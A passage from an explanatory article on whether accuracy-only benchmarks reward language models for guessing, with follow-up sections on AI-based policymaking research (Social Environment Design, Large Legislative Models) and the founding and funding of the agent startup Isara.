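If a question states the penalty for a wrong answer, a single model can in principle adapt its level of caution to any penalty. Without that information, no imperfect model will be best under every penalty. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench, to state the penalty because they think a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

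OpenAI's guide to the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, describes how the team tested open rubrics. They put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the four penalties in the table. They compared questions that stated the scoring with questions that did not. They also tried a consistency check, asking a model the same question twice and abstaining if the answers disagreed. The whole experiment cost about $2,800.

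The scoring matters because a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the consistency check, even if it removed four wrong answers for each right one. On average, the check can only lower accuracy, since it removes some right answers and never adds any. Suppose it removes 5 right answers and 20 wrong ones from every 100. Accuracy falls by 5 points, but the score rises by 15 with a penalty of 1 and by 55 with a penalty of 3.

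### Objections

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the idea that incentives cause hallucination. They argue that a transformer must produce a next word and has no internal sense of what it knows, so "I don't know" is just another learned phrase. They propose an external checker that compares each claim with a structured database and forces the model to abstain when the claim fails the check.

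The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since Kalai and colleagues also think that pretraining leads to errors, and their own example of a program that never hallucinates relies on a database. But the claim that models have no usable sense of uncertainty looks wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test in which GPT-4o's error rate fell steadily as its confidence rose (correlation −0.97). When GPT-4o could abstain, its confidence was the best predictor of whether it did. An abstention can be a learned phrase and still be useful if the model produces it at the right times. OpenAI's announcement also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

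In practice, current models often ignore a stated penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties of up to 100 points for an error. The models typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time, even when their error rates were above 10 percent. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar failure. Scores fell below zero as penalties rose, and telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

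Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that training has to change, and tested this by using the penalty as a training reward. On logic puzzles, a small model trained with a penalty of 1 cut its errors from 15 percent to below 2 percent. It abstained on about 60 percent of the hard puzzles and 10 percent of the easier ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle. These results support Kalai and colleagues' view that incentives shape abstention, and are hard to reconcile with Ackermann and Emanuilov's. They suggest that adding a sentence to a benchmark will achieve little unless developers train for it.

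It is also unclear how well one model can follow every threshold. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to adjust to the penalty in the prompt, it moved in the right direction but only weakly, and did worse than models trained for one penalty each. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier failed attempt at the same problem, whose researchers blamed the noise from training on the full range of thresholds at once.

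*Paper close reading*, a sceptical 2026 blog post about the preprint's abstract and introduction, questions whether benchmarks influence hallucination as much as the preprint claims. It points out that hallucinations fell in leading models while scores kept rising, which is hard to explain if developers train mainly to raise scores. The post also suggests that models may hallucinate because the people or models grading their answers during training can mistake plausible falsehoods for the truth and reward them. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under accuracy scoring, but this doesn't show how much of a real model's behaviour comes from benchmarks. OpenAI's own comparison also suggests that benchmarks don't fully determine behaviour, since GPT-5-thinking-mini learned to abstain on half of SimpleQA while accuracy was still the usual measure.

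Users may not want so much caution, either. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) quotes a commenter who noticed that GPT-5-thinking-mini answered "I don't know" more than half the time: "Nobody would use something that did that". SimpleQA is deliberately hard, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. Evaluators using an open rubric can also ask for a best guess by setting the threshold to zero.

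### How evaluations scored errors in 2026

Major evaluations had not generally adopted penalties for wrong answers by late 2026. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four widely used benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, give no credit for abstaining. Some newer tests report errors separately. According to Live in the Future, Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, publishes a hallucination rate beside accuracy. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy recorded on the test, 57 percent, but when it lacked the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times in ten.

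A prominent evaluation by the research group Epoch AI has moved the other way. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes the group's version of a 1,000-question test that Google built from SimpleQA. Google's own score accounts for how often a model is right when it attempts an answer, but Epoch AI reports only the share of all questions answered correctly. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has also told models that "there's no penalty for being wrong" and asked for their best guess, which is in effect an open rubric with the threshold set to zero. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 percent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 percent, so the scores partly reflected willingness to guess. On average, models declined 15 percent of questions before the change and under 1 percent after it.

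## Research on AI for policymaking and the founding of Isara, 2024 to 2026

At Harvard, Zhang also worked on how AI might help governments choose policies such as tax rates. His collaborators included Henry Gasztowtt, who studied mathematics and computer science at Oxford from 2021 to 2025, according to Christ Church. Zhang's home page lists Gasztowtt among the students Zhang mentored. They co-wrote two papers on the subject in 2024 and founded Isara in 2025.

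### Social Environment Design

The first paper, *Position: Social Environment Design Should be Further Developed for AI-based Policy-Making* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), appeared at the ICML conference. It proposes a research programme and reports no experiments. The nine co-authors, who include Tambe, start from two problems. Economic models give limited foresight about what a policy will do, and politicians may put re-election or special interests ahead of the public. Their answer is a simulation that runs in rounds:

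1. The citizens, who can be people or AI agents, vote on a goal.
2. An AI policymaker sets rules, such as tax rates, to advance that goal.
3. The citizens act in their own interest under those rules.
4. The policymaker sees the result, and the next round starts from wherever the economy ended up.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond. If $\phi$ stands for the rules, $\pi$ for the citizens' behaviour and $w$ for the goal they voted for, the policymaker's task in each round is

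$$\max_{\phi}\; w(\phi,\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\phi_0,\phi)\le\delta$$

The constraint keeps the new rules within a distance $\delta$ of a reference set $\phi_0$, which limits how much the policymaker can change.

Citizens vote on goals and leave the choice of policy to the AI, so they don't have to predict what a tax will do. Zhang and colleagues give three examples of goals: the sum of everyone's payoffs, the geometric mean (which favors payoffs that are balanced as well as large), and the payoff of the worst-off person. To see why the choice of goal matters, suppose three possible rules give three citizens these payoffs.

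| Rule | Payoffs | Sum | Geometric mean | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 4, 1 | **15** | 3.4 | 1 |
| B | 6, 5, 2 | 13 | **3.9** | 2 |
| C | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3.0 | **3** |

Each goal leads to a different rule. The framework also lets the policymaker's own preferences count in the vote that sets the goal. Those preferences could express a moral principle, but they could also produce a government that only maximises revenue, so the framework doesn't guarantee that the policymaker will serve the public.

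The paper's example is a game in which players pick apples. Each player is tempted to pick as fast as possible, but this is ruinous for the group because apples never grow back in an area that has been stripped bare. The policymaker taxes apples at three rates, depending on how many a player has picked, and shares the revenue equally. Suppose the first 10 apples are tax-free, the next 10 are taxed at 20 percent and any beyond that at 50 percent. If one player picks 30 and another picks 10, the first owes 7 apples in tax and each receives 3.5. The gap between them shrinks from 20 apples to 13, and the first player has less reason to pick the last few.

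The voting in this example is rudimentary. Each simulated player has a fixed selfishness score between 0 and 1, and the program averages the scores to decide how much weight to give total output relative to the worst-off player's harvest. Players don't cast ballots, so they can't lie about their preferences. Zhang and colleagues leave untruthful voting to later work. They also leave open how to give simulated citizens people's biases and limited reasoning, whether the economy would settle into a stable state, and who would be accountable for the policymaker's decisions.

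Another problem is that testing each new rule takes a lot of computation, because every simulated citizen has to learn how to respond to it. A practical policymaker therefore has to find good rules in few attempts.

### Language models as policymakers

*Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith et al., 2024) addresses this last problem. Gasztowtt and Benjamin Smith, another of Zhang's mentees, are joint first authors, and Zhang is the last author.

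The leading earlier system was the AI Economist, which uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network that sets tax rates based on inputs such as what the simulated citizens own and how they trade. *The AI Economist* (2021) called its results a first step that was not ready for real-world policy. Gasztowtt and colleagues replaced all of the network's inputs with the number 1, and its performance did not change. Removing the inputs from MetaGrad, a related system, made no difference either. Fixed rates were evidently good enough in those simulations, and the networks had made the search needlessly hard. The researchers acknowledge that a real economy might still need rates that respond to events.

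They instead ask a language model for the rates. In the prompt, they describe the economy, list each policy tried so far with its score and some data on what happened, and ask for the next policy. The simulated citizens, which are reinforcement learning agents, train under the new rules until their behaviour settles. The new policy's score then goes into the next prompt. The language model gets no further training and learns only from this growing record.

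The team tried two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, in three simulations:

- **Harvest** is a version of the apple game with seven players and three tax rates.
- **Clean Up** also has seven players picking apples, but pollution in a river slows the apples' growth. Cleaning the river costs a player ten times what an apple earns, so nobody does it. The policymaker sets separate incentives for picking, cleaning and everything else.
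- **Contextual Escape Room** has five players and a door that opens only when two of them go to the right lever. Players at the open door earn 10 each, while those at the lever lose 1. The best possible total is 28 per step.

The comparison methods were the AI Economist, MetaGrad and three "bandit" algorithms. A bandit algorithm treats each possible policy like a slot machine with an unknown payout, and balances trying new policies against returning to the best one so far. The table gives the number of simulated test steps before each method settled on a policy, and the policymaker's score at that point. A dash means the method never settled or achieved only a trivial score.

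| Method | Harvest: steps | Score | Clean Up: steps | Score | Escape Room: steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36,000 | 46.4 | 90,000 | 35.6 | 32 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51,000 | 44.4 | 89,000 | 39.2 | 34 | 24.4 |
| AI Economist | 984,000 | 44.7 | 2,465,000 | 43.9 | 5,050 | 23.5 |
| ε-greedy bandit | 587,000 | 44.0 | 2,003,000 | 38.2 | 4,840 | 24.0 |
| UCB bandit | 1,574,000 | 47.5 | – | 25.9 | 4,301 | 26.4 |
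| Thompson bandit | 2,195,000 | 32.4 | – | 26.6 | 8,126 | 25.1 |
| MetaGrad | – | 16.5 | – | 16.4 | – | 2.5 |

The language models were far faster in every environment. In Harvest, GPT-4o mini settled on a tax schedule after trying about 12, compared with nearly 1,000 for the AI Economist, although the language models needed three test episodes of 1,000 steps per policy and the other methods needed only one.

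The language models did not always find the best policy. In Clean Up, GPT-4o mini finished 19 percent below the AI Economist and Gemini 11 percent below. The AI Economist raised the reward for cleaning to about 2.75, while Gemini stopped at around 2. Gasztowtt and colleagues noticed that the models avoided extreme values, especially when the incentive was for something other than picking apples. The models also tended to make small changes to earlier answers when larger ones would have worked better.

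Some of the comparisons are uneven. MetaGrad's citizens had only one practice episode per policy, because more would have required too much computation, so its poor scores are weak evidence about the method. The UCB algorithm has to try every option once before it can choose between them, so it inevitably starts slowly.

Much of the language models' advantage came from the description of the problem. When the researchers removed it and asked only for numbers that would maximise an unknown function, performance fell in all three simulations. This supports the idea that the models drew on knowledge from their training. However, overharvesting and pollution are textbook problems, so the advantage could be smaller on an unfamiliar one. The simulations also had at most seven citizens and no voting, so they tested only the policymaker's half of the earlier proposal.

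Gasztowtt, Smith and Zhang all listed an affiliation with Humanity Unleashed, a nonprofit that was trying to build a usable version of the idea. *Creating a Cooperative AI Policymaking Platform through Open Source Collaboration* (Lewington, Vittalam and colleagues, 2024) set out the group's plan in December 2024, and Zhang was one of its many co-authors. The group planned to find out what the public values, have a language model propose policies to match, and train a model on policy data to predict the effects of different choices. Benevity's charity profile, *Humanity Unleashed Inc*, describes roughly 150 researchers working on 12 subprojects. The group's recruitment page names David Bell as a project lead. Zhang's exact role is unclear.

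### Leaving OpenAI

Zhang most likely left OpenAI in June 2025, the date given by The Next Web. Republic World reports that Isara was founded the same month. Both articles appeared after The Wall Street Journal reported on the company in March 2026 and probably drew on that report, so they may amount to a single source.

The publication dates are consistent with a June departure. The two OpenAI publications that credit Zhang came out in August and September 2025, but such credits usually reflect where a person did the work. *Nature* received the hallucination paper on 1 July 2025, so the team had a version by then. The published version lists Isara as Zhang's present address, which confirms the move but not its date.

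The outdated home page is harder to explain, because someone added the hallucination paper to it at least two months after the reported departure without updating Zhang's employer. A copy saved in February 2026 still listed the old employer. Zhang may have overlooked the entry, or may have kept a formal tie to OpenAI for a while after starting the company.

### Isara

Isara's software is meant to let its agents communicate, divide up a task and combine their results. The company plans to sell predictions to investment firms first, then expand into biotechnology and geopolitical analysis. By March 2026 it had hired about a dozen researchers from Google, Meta and OpenAI but had no product on the market.

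That month the company announced that it had raised $94 million at a valuation of $650 million. The investors included OpenAI, Amity Ventures, the former talent agent Michael Ovitz and the hedge fund manager Stanley Druckenmiller. The Information had earlier reported that Isara was seeking a valuation of $1 billion. OpenAI's share of the money is not public. The Next Web at one point attributes the whole $94 million to OpenAI, which conflicts with its own list of backers.

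Isara's connection to its founders' ICML paper is fairly loose, although The Next Web calls the paper the company's "intellectual foundation." Both projects involve designing a system in which many agents produce a good collective result, but the citizens in the paper pursue their own interests, while Isara's agents are supposed to work together on a shared task. Zhang and colleagues listed scaling to thousands of agents as an open problem. In the follow-up paper's experiments, only the policymaker was a language model. Neither paper provides evidence that thousands of language-model agents can cooperate.

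Isara's main public evidence is a demonstration in which about 2,000 agents forecast the price of gold. According to Shopifreaks, it took place at an Allen and Co. conference in early 2026. None of the coverage gives the forecast, the period it covered or how accurate it was. A single correct forecast would prove little, since a guess about whether gold will rise or fall is often right. A useful test would compare many of the group's forecasts with those of a single agent and a simple statistical model.

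The number of agents may also be a poor guide to accuracy, because averaging does not remove errors that the agents share, just as voting did not remove shared errors in Zhang's chess research. If 2,000 equally good forecasters made independent errors, averaging their forecasts would make the typical error about 45 times smaller. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all ran on the same model and read the same news, averaging would reduce the typical error by only 29 percent, and adding more agents would barely help. Dividing up the research could bring other benefits, but Isara has not publicly explained how its system combines the agents' work.

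In March 2026, The Next Web raised a different doubt, that even one agent could struggle with a complex task, and that among thousands, errors might cascade, goals might conflict and hallucinations might compound. Existing tools such as LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen typically coordinated small numbers of agents on fairly structured tasks. The risk depends on how the agents are arranged. A chain of 100 steps, each 99 percent reliable, succeeds only 37 percent of the time. If agents work in parallel and check one another, a single mistake does less damage.

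In November 2026 Alike, a startup founded by researchers from Oxford and MIT, announced $5.5 million in funding for software that, like Isara's, coordinates thousands of agents. Its agents learn from one another's work through a shared environment, an approach the company compares to natural swarms. This could avoid the need for direct messages between agents, which would be hard to manage at scale because 2,000 agents form almost two million pairs. The funding doesn't establish whether such systems are reliable.

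A June 2026 profile of Isara on NeuronFeed repeats earlier reports of the March funding round and the gold demonstration, and mentions no product. No launch, further funding or interview with Zhang about the company had come to light by early December 2026.
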